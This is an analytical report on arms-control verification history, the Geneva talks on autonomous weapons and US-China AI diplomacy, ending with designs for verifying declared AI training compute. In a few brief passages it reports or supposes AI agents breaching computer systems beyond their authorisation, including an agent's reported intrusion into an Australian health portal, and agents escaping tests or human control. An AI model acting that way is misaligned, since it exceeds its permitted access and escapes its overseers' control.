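The 1963 dispute over inspections for nuclear tests was both technical and political. Early that year the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a ban on all nuclear tests, and Washington asked for seven. Inspections were needed because seismologists could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake. But *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) points out that neither number came from a seismologist. Each was a political judgement about how much uncertainty a government could accept. The treaty signed later that year did not ban underground tests, the only kind that required inspections.

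Opponents of a full test ban later also cited the fact that a state can muffle a nuclear explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity. How well this would hide a test depended on the rock, the cavity's construction and any other traces the test left. Opponents assumed conditions that favoured the cheater and treated any remaining chance of evasion as fatal to the treaty. Daley expects similar arguments about limits on AI training, and thinks some objections will expose real defects while others will serve to block a deal.

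One way to distinguish between objections to verification is to ask what checks each objector would accept. Leahy required tested inspection methods, though nobody could fully test them in the Soviet Union before Moscow agreed to something. Mahley said that no modification would make the protocol work, which was either an honest finding about biology or a sign that the administration had stopped looking for a solution. He promised new ideas within months, but by The Trench's account the United States hesitated to engage on verification for most of the next quarter-century.

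The United States accepted inspections of its own chemical industry in the 1990s, so it did not reject every treaty that exposed private companies. Mahley's explanation of why biology is different relies on facts that others can check, including the number of facilities and how much they resemble each other. The claim that the protocol was unverifiable therefore looks mostly like a finding, combined with a high standard for success. The 2004 claim about fissile material looks more like a policy preference, because it changed with the president.

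How well Mahley's numerical argument applies to AI depends on where a limit is set. Data centres with many thousands of advanced chips are few and conspicuous, like the plants that make ingredients for chemical weapons. Under the MIRI draft, however, inspectors would have to account for every cluster of more than sixteen H100-equivalents. Such clusters could fit in an ordinary building, and there would probably be a great many of them. A government could truthfully call that limit unverifiable and use this as an excuse to avoid discussing a higher one that covered only the large data centres.

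### When refusals gave way

Some governments later reversed their refusals, and none of these reversals depended mainly on a new way of detecting violations. The Soviet Union accepted foreign inspectors at its missile sites in 1987, under new leadership. The United States dropped its objection to verifying a fissile material ban after an election. It also moved from opposing the UN process on information weapons to supporting it, after large attacks on Estonia and Georgia had shown what such weapons could do to a connected society.

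Better technical methods have helped in other cases, though slowly. An international group of scientists spent two decades developing and testing ways to monitor a full nuclear test ban, and negotiators built their work into the 1996 treaty. Daley takes this as evidence that joint testing can come before political agreement. But the US Senate rejected the treaty in 1999, partly over verification, and the treaty has still not entered into force.

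The United States accepted a limit on space weapons when the limit became narrower. In April 2022 it promised to stop destroying satellites in tests of missiles launched from the ground or air. Such a test is easy to verify because it scatters debris that many countries can track. The United States also gave up little, since it had already shown that it could hit a satellite, and the promise let it keep its missiles. That December, 155 states voted for a UN resolution calling on others to make the same commitment. Russia and China, which had spent fourteen years promoting a treaty on weapons in space, voted against the resolution.

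## The negotiations on autonomous weapons

States have discussed limits on autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014, in the longest-running attempt to set binding rules for a military use of AI. The United States, Russia and Israel take part in the talks but have refused a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty.

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without a person approving each strike. Someone activates it, and it attacks whatever its sensors match to a stored description of a target. That person may not know what it will hit, or when or where. Anews, a Turkish news site, explains that many military drones are not autonomous, because a remote operator chooses the target, and that some autonomous weapons do not use AI. For more than forty years, warships have carried guns that can fire automatically at incoming missiles.

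The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, considers autonomous weapons a present danger. The ICRC's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) describes them as already in use and spreading fast. AP's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* more cautiously reports activists' accounts of a few uses in conflict zones but no widespread deployment.

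### A convention with 128 vetoes

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty on weapons that cause excessive suffering or have indiscriminate effects. Separate protocols restrict particular weapons, including mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. The convention's 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a new protocol. If each party independently had a 99 per cent chance of accepting a text, all 128 would accept it only about 28 per cent of the time.

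A new protocol binds only the states that separately consent to it. Russia could therefore allow a protocol on autonomous weapons to be adopted and never join it. Blocking the protocol makes more sense if Russia also wants to avoid a legal standard that other governments could use to criticise its weapons or pressure its suppliers.

### Twelve years of preparation

In 2013 the parties agreed to hold informal expert meetings, which took place in 2014, 2015 and 2016, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. The parties then set up a Group of Governmental Experts, which any party could join.

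At the convention's review conference in December 2021, supporters of a treaty tried to turn these discussions into negotiations. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2021) counts 40 countries that wanted new law and blames mainly Russia, the United States, India and Israel for blocking it. Human Rights Watch campaigns for a ban, but Anews' *No clear mandate for negotiations on outlawing killer robots* (2021) also reports that Russia and the United States were opposed. The United States proposed two years of work on a voluntary code of conduct, but the proposal attracted little support. The conference settled for ten more days of discussion in 2022.

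In 2023 the parties gave the expert group the more specific task of agreeing on "a set of elements of an instrument", without deciding whether the instrument would be legally binding. The group met for 30 days over three years and adopted its report by consensus on 4 September 2026. The group's Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, presented the report to other diplomats the following week, in a session transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The report describes what counts as a lethal autonomous weapon and confirms that international humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war, applies to such weapons. It also calls for human judgement and control, and sets out measures on risk and accountability.

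Delegations weakened the text to reach consensus. The ICRC had judged an earlier draft a strong enough basis for treaty negotiations. Austria then complained that a few delegations had proposed fundamental changes at the last minute. Brazil said the final text no longer mentioned reliability, predictability or traceability and had weaker language on prohibitions. Both countries still thought it was enough to start negotiating.

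### The word "negotiate"

Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition of campaign groups, reported that by August 2026 more than 70 states, 66 of them parties to the convention, had said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the group's draft. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiations on that basis before the Seventh Review Conference opened on 16 November. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) called for a mandate to finish a protocol within one year.

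Around 100 countries supported binding rules on a short timetable, and the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to Reuters' *Nations agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*. Russian objections to the rules of procedure forced the conference to cancel some formal meetings. On the last night, negotiators argued for hours over a few words and finished after 4 a.m. on Saturday 21 November.

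One of those words was "negotiate", which some delegations would not accept. AP reports that it was replaced with "elaborate". The Turkish newspaper Yeni Şafak has "develop", but its version comes from a French-language Swiss broadcaster, so translation probably explains the difference. The conference gave the expert group two more years, 2027 and 2028, to produce an instrument and recommend its legal form. The recommendation could be for a binding protocol, but any party will be able to block it.

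The new mandate is a small advance because the group must now write an instrument, not just list what one might contain. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said the path to a binding agreement was "still open", according to Anews. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, had wanted a treaty by the end of 2026.

Diplomats said that Russia had deliberately obstructed the talks, while the Americans had looked for a text everyone could accept, according to Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, a Romanian retelling of a Guardian report. The United States still would not commit to a binding protocol.

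Opposition may also extend beyond the three countries Reuters named. Antena 3 reports that Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Turkey preferred a non-binding agreement, which is hard to reconcile with its description of European and NATO states as supporting a new protocol or being open to one. In September France had said that the next mandate could be for negotiations, but offered to work on a mandate that everyone could accept. Some governments may favor a treaty in principle but be unwilling to oppose the United States and Russia to get one.

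### The case against new rules

In September Russia told the other parties that humanitarian law already applies in full to weapons that use AI and that it saw no convincing argument for further restrictions. That law does require armed forces to distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and take precautions before attacking.

Supporters of a treaty reply that these duties are hard to carry out when the commander does not know what the weapon will strike. Austria argued that without common rules, each country would interpret the law in its own way. The American statement in September gives this reply some support, because it listed how existing law applies to autonomous weapons among the issues that needed more work. Washington can fairly say that clarifying a law is different from writing a new one, but its statement weakens any claim that the present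 rules are already clear.

Opponents have also argued that a treaty is premature because nobody can define the weapons. This argument weakened in September, when all the participating states agreed on a description, which the United States praised as flexible and clear. Some technical questions remain, such as when a software change should require a state to repeat its legal review of a weapon. India added that the technology is still developing quickly and that rules should not obstruct legitimate research. New Zealand thought states could settle the remaining questions during negotiations, and Austria said that another round of discussion would not settle them.

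Another objection to a treaty is that autonomous weapons are militarily useful. Russia said that they have large advantages and could reduce the harm done in war. India asked others to recognise that countries face different security conditions, and warned against stigmatising new technologies. If autonomous weapons were more accurate, a broad ban could lead to more civilian deaths. But the treaty most supporters want would prohibit some systems and regulate others. A state could keep weapons that were predictable and under human control, so the objection is stronger against a total ban than against this treaty.

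None of these three governments cited the difficulty of verification as a reason in its September statement. Of the explanations for earlier refusals, protecting a military advantage seems to fit best, at least for Russia.

### What China has supported

In 2021 Human Rights Watch listed China among the 40 countries calling for new law on autonomous weapons, with the qualification "on use only". China was willing to ban their use while leaving states free to develop and produce them. It has neither led the opposition to a treaty nor sponsored one.

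China also uses a narrow definition of the weapons it would ban. Its 2022 working paper for the expert group lists five characteristics of unacceptable autonomous weapons: they are lethal, operate without any human intervention throughout their task, cannot be stopped once started, kill indiscriminately, and evolve by learning in ways that exceed human expectations. Few armies would want such a weapon, so banning it would restrict China very little. A drone that chose its own targets but could be switched off would not meet the definition.

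In September 2026 China welcomed the expert group's report, supported the "continuous development of rules", and asked for a mandate acceptable to everyone. Unlike Brazil and Mexico, it did not ask for a negotiating mandate at that meeting. Antena 3 lists China among the states that in November supported a protocol or were open to one, but does not specify which position China took. China's support has therefore been real but limited, and it has committed China to little while Russia and the United States were blocking a treaty anyway.

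### Votes and summits outside the convention

No country can veto a UN General Assembly resolution, but these resolutions do not bind states. The Assembly has voted on a resolution about autonomous weapons every year since 2023. The United Nations' *First Committee Approves New Resolution on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* covers the first vote, in the Assembly's disarmament committee. The table gives the final votes for 2024 and 2025, from the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2024) and *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025).

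| Vote | For | Against | Abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| First Committee, 2023 | 164 | 5 | 8 |
| General Assembly, December 2024 | 166 | 3 | 15 |
| General Assembly, December 2025 | 164 | 6 | 7 |

China abstained in 2023 and again in 2024. India and Israel also abstained in 2024, while Belarus, North Korea and Russia voted against the resolution (Human Rights Watch, 2024). The 2025 resolution asked the convention's parties to finish the set of elements "with a view to future negotiation" (Stop Killer Robots, 2025). In October 2026, 163 states voted in the First Committee for a resolution that, according to the ICRC, called on states to negotiate an instrument.

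A month later, only about 100 countries supported binding rules in Geneva. An "instrument" can be a political declaration, so a government could vote for the resolution without wanting a treaty. Many of the Assembly's 193 members are also outside the convention. Fewer governments are therefore ready to accept a legal limit than voted with the large majorities in New York.

The United States has become less willing to support even non-binding texts on military AI. In December 2025 it voted with Russia, Israel, North Korea and Burundi against a General Assembly resolution that arranged informal exchanges on the subject. The resolution passed by 167 votes to 5, with 5 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025). China neither opposed it nor abstained.

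A separate series of summits on responsible military AI began in The Hague in 2023 and moved to Seoul the next year, where the United States endorsed a non-binding "blueprint for action" and China did not. At the third summit, in the Spanish city of A Coruña in February 2026, 35 of the 85 countries attending endorsed a declaration of principles. Britain, France and Germany signed it, but the United States and China declined. They are unlikely to have declined because they wanted better inspections, since the declaration was voluntary and contained nothing to inspect.

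### Checking a software setting

A drone might have one mode in which it shows its operator a possible target and waits for approval, and another in which it attacks without waiting. The difference could be a single line in a settings file. An inspector might read the software and find the approval step in place, but the owner could install another version the next day. Inspectors who counted warheads under New START did not have this problem, because nobody could add a warhead to a missile remotely. Vaynman and Volpe therefore put drones in their "dead zone" of technologies with almost no arms control agreements.

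States also disagree about what the operator must do. Russia wants each government to choose its own forms and methods of human control, which would leave an inspector with no common standard to apply. The United States has proposed, as a confidence-building measure, that governments voluntarily share how they carry out their legal duties. Such exchanges would not show whether a particular army had turned off the approval step.

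A treaty could require weapons to keep tamper-resistant records of who approved each strike, and let investigators examine those records after a suspicious attack. This would need the kind of traceability that Brazil wanted to keep in the text. But the records would also show how an army finds its targets and how quickly it can strike, so few armies would hand them over during a war. A recorded approval might also involve very little real control, since an operator who approved 1,000 strikes in a ten-hour shift would have an average of 36 seconds for each.

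Investigators could also look for evidence on the battlefield. If a drone found and hit a moving vehicle after jamming had cut its radio link, nobody was steering it at that moment. An operator might still have selected the vehicle beforehand, which some proposed rules would allow. Anews notes that public information often does not establish how much humans were involved in an attack.

A ban can work without inspectors when armies do not much want the weapon. The convention's protocol on blinding lasers has no inspection system, yet such lasers have not become common on battlefields. Armies have more reason to want autonomy, because a drone that needs no radio link can keep working under jamming. A country that complied with a ban could lose many more drones than an enemy that cheated. The lack of a good way to verify limits on autonomous weapons is therefore a serious problem, even though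 the leading opponents of a ban have not emphasized it.

### The landmine precedent

Supporters of a ban could leave the convention and write a treaty among themselves. Stop Killer Robots has suggested starting in the General Assembly. Singapore warned in September that a treaty would hardly be effective if the states most capable of developing and using the weapons stayed out. South Africa, which wants negotiations, also opposed moving them out of the convention.

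Campaigners usually respond by citing landmines. In 1996 the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons tightened its rules on mines but could not agree on a ban. Canada then invited willing states to negotiate separately, and they completed the Ottawa treaty banning antipersonnel mines the following year. More than 160 countries joined, though the United States, Russia, China, India and Israel did not.

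The treaty had a considerable effect without them. Its members destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines, and recorded deaths and injuries from mines and other explosive remnants fell by more than half between 1999 and 2013. Although the United States did not join, it hardly used antipersonnel mines in the two decades after the treaty. This record counts against diplomats' claim to Anews in 2021 that a ban on autonomous weapons would be of little use without the countries that produce them.

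The Mine Ban Treaty has done worse where its members fear attack. Russia has laid mines on a huge scale in Ukraine since 2022. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland have since left the treaty, and Ukraine has declared its obligations suspended. Human Rights Watch lists all of these six countries except Finland as abstaining in the 2024 vote on autonomous weapons. They would probably be reluctant to join a ban on autonomous weapons that did not bind Russia, and might leave if they did join.

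Landmines were also easier to give up. Most armies had other ways to defend ground, and deminers could dig up a mine and identify it. Autonomous weapons are becoming more useful, and their wreckage may not show whether a person approved the attack. A treaty among willing states could still set a common standard and discourage its members from buying or selling the worst systems, but it would be much less likely to restrain Russia or the United States. The precedent is even weaker for a limit on the largest AI training runs, because a treaty without the United States and China would leave out the countries that conduct most of them.

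## The diplomatic record on advanced AI

Governments have not yet opened formal negotiations on a binding limit for general-purpose AI. They have held talks and signed voluntary statements, or refused to sign them. In November 2023 the United States and China signed the Bletchley Declaration at a British summit. The declaration acknowledged that the most capable AI models could cause catastrophic harm but set no limits on them.

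### Geneva and Lima, 2024

Later that month Presidents Biden and Xi met at Woodside, California, and authorised official talks on AI risks. The delegations met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. American participants remember the Chinese side turning the conversation to export controls, and the Chinese foreign ministry's account is broadly consistent with this. According to Pakistan Today's *China, US engage in in-depth, professional and constructive exchanges on AI* (2024), the ministry praised the exchanges but said China had taken a "firm stance" on American "restrictions and suppression".

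US export controls had restricted sales of advanced chips to China since October 2022. From Beijing's point of view, the country that now wanted to discuss the dangers of AI was already limiting China's compute.

In Lima that November, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans must control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Los Angeles Times describes this as an agreement to keep AI out of nuclear command and control. *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (Lonergan, 2026) quotes the American wording, which is narrower. Under that wording, an AI system could still sift radar data or recommend targets, as long as a person made the decision to launch. The promise also required little new from Washington, because the United States, Britain and France had made a similar one in 2022.

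Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, valued the agreement mainly as a precedent and advised Trump's incoming team to continue the dialogue. He found the new administration "far more laissez-faire" and not very interested.

### Paris and the rejection of global governance

At an AI summit in Paris in February 2025, about 60 countries, including China and India, signed a closing statement calling for AI to be inclusive, safe and sustainable. The United States and Britain declined to sign. Vice President JD Vance told the summit that he had come to talk about "AI opportunity" rather than AI safety, and warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry. Britain said it declined because the statement was too vague about global governance and did not deal properly with national security.

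The Paris statement was voluntary and limited nothing, so the difficulty of verification cannot explain why the United States refused to sign it. Later American statements suggest a dislike of international bodies. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected any attempt by such bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance of AI". He repeated this at a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, although the United States, like China, signed the summit's voluntary declaration.

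Trump took the same position at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen in November 2026. VOA reports that he opposed "any form of globalist regulation", called AI "almost completely good" and said its "bad elements" needed watching. These statements do not rule out a deal between two governments.

### Mythos and the return to talks

In April 2026 Anthropic restricted access to a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, because it was so good at breaking into computer systems. The Los Angeles Times reported that alarm over Mythos in Washington and Beijing led officials to discuss an emergency channel before Trump's visit to China in May. Part of the alarm in China was about falling behind. Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department under Biden and attended the Geneva talks, said that Mythos had impressed many Chinese technologists "to the point of despair".

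The channel was still only an American proposal on 20 September, when the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, met China's Vice Premier, He Lifeng, in New York. The Business Times' *Bessent hails 'very successful' China talks on AI, trade* reports that the Americans proposed that the two countries notify each other of national security incidents involving AI. The US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer, said that export controls were not on the AI agenda. The two sides had therefore, at least formally, set aside the subject that had dominated in Geneva.

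China's commerce ministry called the meeting the first AI dialogue under the two countries' economic and trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Finance and trade officials now led the talks, whereas diplomats and security officials had led them in 2024. The finance and trade officials already met regularly, which made AI easier to add to their agenda, but including it in trade consultations also made the AI talks more vulnerable to a trade dispute. The current trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

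Days later, at the Washington summit, the presidents approved the incident channel and what the White House called the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with the next exchange due by November. In its account, which Lonergan also quotes, China referred more generally to preventing the "misuse and abuse of AI" and keeping it under human control.

Neither side said which incidents would require a call or what the caller would have to report (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, suggested to VOA that one trigger could be an autonomous AI agent gaining unauthorised access to computers in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI cyberattack that shut down a hospital.

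Triolo added that each government would first have to make its own AI companies report serious incidents. Without such reports, a hotline between presidents is of little use, because neither may know that an incident has happened. For example, an OpenAI agent breached an Australian government health portal in June 2026, but the Australian government did not hear of it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026).

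Even a hotline involves some trade-off between transparency and security. A useful warning that an AI agent had escaped from a test would reveal to the other government what the agent could do and perhaps how it got out. Triolo thinks how long the channel lasts will depend on how well it protects sensitive information.

### What happened in November

On 10 November, Bessent said that the United States had begun a new round of AI dialogue with China, according to *美财政部长：美国和中国启动新一轮人工智能对话* (2026), a report by the Russian state outlet Sputnik. *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a report in the Taiwanese newspaper UDN, says that he meant preparations for a new round had begun, and that both sides had confirmed a meeting for 27 November. As of 5 December, neither government appeared to have announced that the meeting had taken place, or any result from it. It may have been held without an announcement, or it may not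 have taken place by the planned date.

Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for the two countries to coordinate against AI safety risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control", in the words of Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The understanding on human involvement in major military operations, which Bessent described the next day, went further. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, and that they still have to decide what counts as a major operation and how much human involvement is enough.

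Trump also told reporters that he and Xi would "do some joint guardrails, the two of us". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no details of what the guardrails would contain or when the two countries would negotiate them. The remark was still a change of tone for Trump, who had argued that regulation would help China.

The chip dispute continued throughout. Washington issued its rule against remote chip renting three days before the Shenzhen meeting, and two Chinese ministries objected.

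### Accepting talks and refusing limits

Lonergan classifies the September arrangements as confidence-building measures. They would not slow either country's AI development or change the balance of AI power between them, and they include no means of verification or enforcement. She wrote before the Shenzhen meeting. The understanding that Bessent described there comes closer to a limit, because it would forbid an AI system from starting a major operation by itself. But the promise is oral and its terms are undefined, so a government could interpret it however it liked.

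Such measures are popular partly because they are easier to adopt than treaties. Lawfare points out that in the United States they do not need congressional approval. CNAS (2021) had already suggested using them to reduce the danger of accidental conflict from military AI.

| Proposal | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Official talks on AI risks | Accepted in 2024; little interest in 2025; accepted in 2026 | Accepted in 2024 and 2026 |
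| Channel for AI incidents | Proposed in 2026 | Accepted |
| Human control of nuclear decisions | Accepted | Accepted |
| Voluntary Paris statement | Refused | Signed |
| Global governance through international bodies | Rejected | Supports |
| Slower development of the most advanced AI | Refused | Dismissed as "fear-mongering" |
| Foreign inspection of data centres | No formal proposal to answer | No formal proposal to answer |

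The two governments differ most over international bodies and are closest in their opposition to slowing AI development. Trump had ruled out "putting on brakes". Chinese officials were also resisting calls from American technology leaders to pace development for safety, and The Business Times reports that the foreign ministry used the word "fear-mongering". Beijing's reaction counts against the argument, made by some Americans, that limits would benefit China by slowing the leader. If Chinese officials believed this, they would have had reason to encourage limits.

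### Whether confidence-building leads to limits

The best precedent comes from Europe. In the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, 35 states agreed to give 21 days' notice of military exercises involving more than 25,000 troops. The Stockholm agreement of 1986 lowered the threshold to 13,000, doubled the notice to 42 days and let states demand inspections that the host could not refuse outright. The Soviet Union had never accepted such inspections on its own territory. The INF Treaty followed in 1987, and a 1990 treaty capped tanks, artillery and aircraft in Europe. The sequence took fifteen years, and its later steps came after Mikhail Gorbachev took power.

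The Cuban Missile Crisis frightened Washington and Moscow into action, and it probably led to both their first hotline, set up in June 1963, and the partial ban on nuclear tests they signed that August. The treaty followed the hotline quickly, but the two governments had been negotiating about tests since 1958.

Other confidence-building measures have lasted for decades without leading to limits. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1972 on rules to prevent dangerous incidents at sea, but they never negotiated a treaty limiting their surface fleets. India and Pakistan have exchanged lists of their nuclear installations every year since 1992 and have continued to build weapons.

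The United States and China have a discouraging record with hotlines. Their defence ministries have had a telephone link since 2008, but in February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China declined the US defence secretary's request for a call.

Mythos gave both governments a common fear, which Weisiger regards as more important to arms control than a balance of forces. That fear has helped restart talks but has not yet produced a limit. Chris McGuire, the former National Security Council official, thinks September's modest results may be close to the most the relationship allows. Running the channel could still help each government enforce a later limit at home, because each would need rules requiring companies to report AI incidents and staff who understand those incidents.

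### China's position

Chinese officials have some reason to suspect a trap, because the United States already restricts their access to chips and a limit set now could keep China in second place. Goldstein and Salib would therefore back an offer with the threat of throttling.

As an alternative, China publicly supports governing AI through the United Nations, where it would have many allies. A foreign ministry spokesperson said in September 2026 that the UN should be the "main channel" and that China was also willing to keep talking to the United States, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a world AI cooperation organisation, probably to be based in Shanghai. He presented it as a way to share AI with developing countries and coordinate rules. He did not propose that it inspect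 data centres or cap training runs, so China has not offered to accept a limit by supporting global governance.

American officials who heard their Chinese counterparts dismiss runaway AI as academic may have underestimated the Chinese government's concern about it. China's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, which technical bodies under the internet regulator released in September 2025, discusses the danger that future systems will escape human control and the risk that models will spread knowledge of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. The framework is guidance rather than law, but it covers many of the dangers that American delegates had wanted to discuss in Geneva. Lonergan writes that China also judges AI's dangers by how they could affect the Communist Party's hold on power, a concern that American negotiators are unlikely to share.

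People disagree about how much China wants the most powerful general systems. Scott Kennedy of the Center for Strategic and International Studies told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese believe in "multiple races" and concentrate on using AI across their economy. Sullivan thinks China is less focused on AGI and therefore takes extreme risks less seriously. Remler doubts that China is less focused on AGI and thinks it is behind because it lacks compute, as heads of its leading laboratories have said. If Remler is right, a compute cap would deny China what it most needs to catch up.

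A proposal from Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy avoids these problems by starting the dialogue with misuse by non-state actors, such as criminals using AI for cyberattacks or terrorists using it to make biological weapons. Neither government would have to restrain its own programme or decide who was ahead. For the same reason, an agreement on this subject would be little evidence of whether either would accept a limit on itself.

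### The American argument from its lead

Trump estimated in September that the United States was ahead by "at least a year, maybe a year and a half", CBS News reports. He added, "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other." He was talking about sharing technology, but the argument would also apply to inspections, because inspectors would have to enter the leader's data centres, where the more valuable secrets are.

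Bessent also argues on security grounds that American laboratories must keep their lead because it is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. On this view, a limit would be dangerous even if both sides obeyed it, because it would stop the United States from building better defences. Bessent has also warned that "there is no day after tomorrow" if China wins the AI race.

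If the United States is 18 months ahead, it could slow down for a few months and still be well in front, so Trump's figures support his confidence better than they support his refusal to slow down. A lead of six to seven months, which is ChinaTalk's estimate, would leave much less room, but it would also make a mutual limit more valuable to Washington, because the alternative is a close race.

McGuire observes that China is close enough to believe it can catch up. A leader who expects to stay ahead and a follower who expects to overtake cannot both be right, but both will prefer racing to a freeze.

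### Pacing proposals from inside the industry

On 28 July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development, in which AI systems do much of the work of building their successors. They wanted the ability to slow down, rather than an immediate slowdown. The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, argued before the September talks that important groups might not take up the idea until the American or Chinese government treated pacing as at least possible. It thought a deal would require mutual self-interest rather than mutual trust.

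Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for a slowdown in September, and Elon Musk and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind supported him. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei set out American legislation that would require risk assessments and outside testing, put evaluators inside laboratories and let the government block dangerous training runs. Developers would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He opposes a general pause.

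This would be a binding limit on American companies under American law, with no commitment from China. How much of the American lead would be lost again depends on its size. If development stopped entirely during the wait and China did not slow down, 60 to 90 days would use up roughly a third to a half of a lead of six and a half months, or a sixth to a quarter of a one-year lead. The actual loss from a single wait would be smaller because other work would continue, but the losses would add up if there were a wait before every new generation of models.

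David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). The term means that companies shape rules to suit themselves. Large developers could afford the required testing more easily than small ones, which is a reason to examine how the rules would treat new competitors but is not evidence about whether the waiting period would make AI safer.

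### The Manchester Compact

On 30 November 2026 Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, called on all nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. In 2027 Britain will hold the presidency of the G20, a group of large economies that includes the United States, China and Russia. Burnham wants to use the presidency to negotiate a "Manchester Compact". According to the UK Prime Minister's Office, the compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial use.

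The first should be easy, since Xi and Trump have both endorsed some form of human control. Disclosure would extend the US-China incident channel to other countries. The independent checks could matter most for arms control, but Burnham has not said who would carry them out or whether a government could refuse them. The G20 works by consensus and has no inspectors, so the compact would probably be a voluntary statement.

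Trump's opposition to "globalist regulation" is an obstacle. Britain might do better by presenting the compact as a set of promises between governments, with each government carrying out its own. Washington would accept this more easily, but it would be harder for others to check whether a government had kept its promises.

### Critics who expect China to cheat

Many American opponents of a slowdown doubt that China would honour an agreement. In a 2025 interview, Vance asked what would happen if the United States paused and China did not, and feared that Americans might become "enslaved" to Chinese AI. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace told the Los Angeles Times that some Americans wonder whether China's stated focus on practical applications conceals an AGI programme "hidden in the mountains somewhere".

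These critics have some evidence from past agreements. In 2015 Xi and President Obama promised that neither government would knowingly support hacking to steal trade secrets, and American officials later accused China of breaking the promise. According to the Los Angeles Times, Washington now believes that its cyber agreements with Beijing, and the terms on which China entered the World Trade Organization, put American companies at a disadvantage.

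Developers can also get around a compute cap without a hidden data centre by using distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. This gives the new model much of the stronger one's ability with far less computing. In April 2026 the White House accused Chinese actors of doing this to American models on an "industrial scale", though it did not accuse the Chinese government of endorsing it. Inspectors counting FLOP in China could find every count below the cap while Chinese models kept improving. American companies could reduce the problem by detecting and blocking such use, but a treaty would have to specify whether distillation was allowed.

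These objections are strong against a limit that relies on promises. But the 2015 agreement had no inspectors, so its failure does not show that China would evade a limit with inspectors. The employees partly answer the objections in their letter by asking for verification tools before a limit. Admiral Leahy wanted the same order in 1946, when nobody could test inspection methods inside the Soviet Union. Today Chinese data centres use many of the same Nvidia chips as American ones, so engineers in both countries could test monitoring equipment on identical hardware before either government signed an agreement.

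## Engineering designs for checking declared computing

Several research groups have designed systems that would let the operator of an AI data centre prove that it has declared its computing accurately, without showing inspectors the model weights or other secret data. These designs apply only to data centres that both sides know about.

Many designs for checking declared computing build on a 2023 proposal by Yonadav Shavit. The operator of a data centre would keep a transcript of each training run, containing the training data, the settings, the random numbers and copies of the weights saved at regular intervals. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) explains how a verifier would use it. The verifier would pick a few short segments of the run and repeat the training from one saved copy to the next, in a data centre that both sides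 trust. If the results match, that part of the transcript passes the check. A 100-day run with hourly copies has 2,400 segments, so repeating 24 of them would take 1 per cent of the original computing.

An operator might still be able to invent a transcript that passes this test without doing the training. Baker and colleagues therefore want proof both that the declared work gives the declared result and that nobody could in practice have produced the transcript any other way. Researchers have suggested tests for the second condition, but it is unclear which would be enough.

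Confirmed transcripts also help to rule out hidden work, because a site has a fixed number of chip-hours. A site with 10,000 chips has 240,000 chip-hours a day. If the verifier can confirm how the site used 235,000 of them, only 5,000 remain for anything else. This accounting is harder with real workloads. For example, chips often repeat calculations to save memory, so the verifier has to judge how much computing a declared job really needed.

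### What three design studies expect

Scher and Thiergart, who wrote their study at MIRI, rated several dozen methods for feasibility and development time. Some of their ratings from November 2024 are:

| Method | Feasibility | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Register of chips, their owners and locations | High | Under 1 year |
| Inspectors counting chips in data centres | High | Under 1 year |
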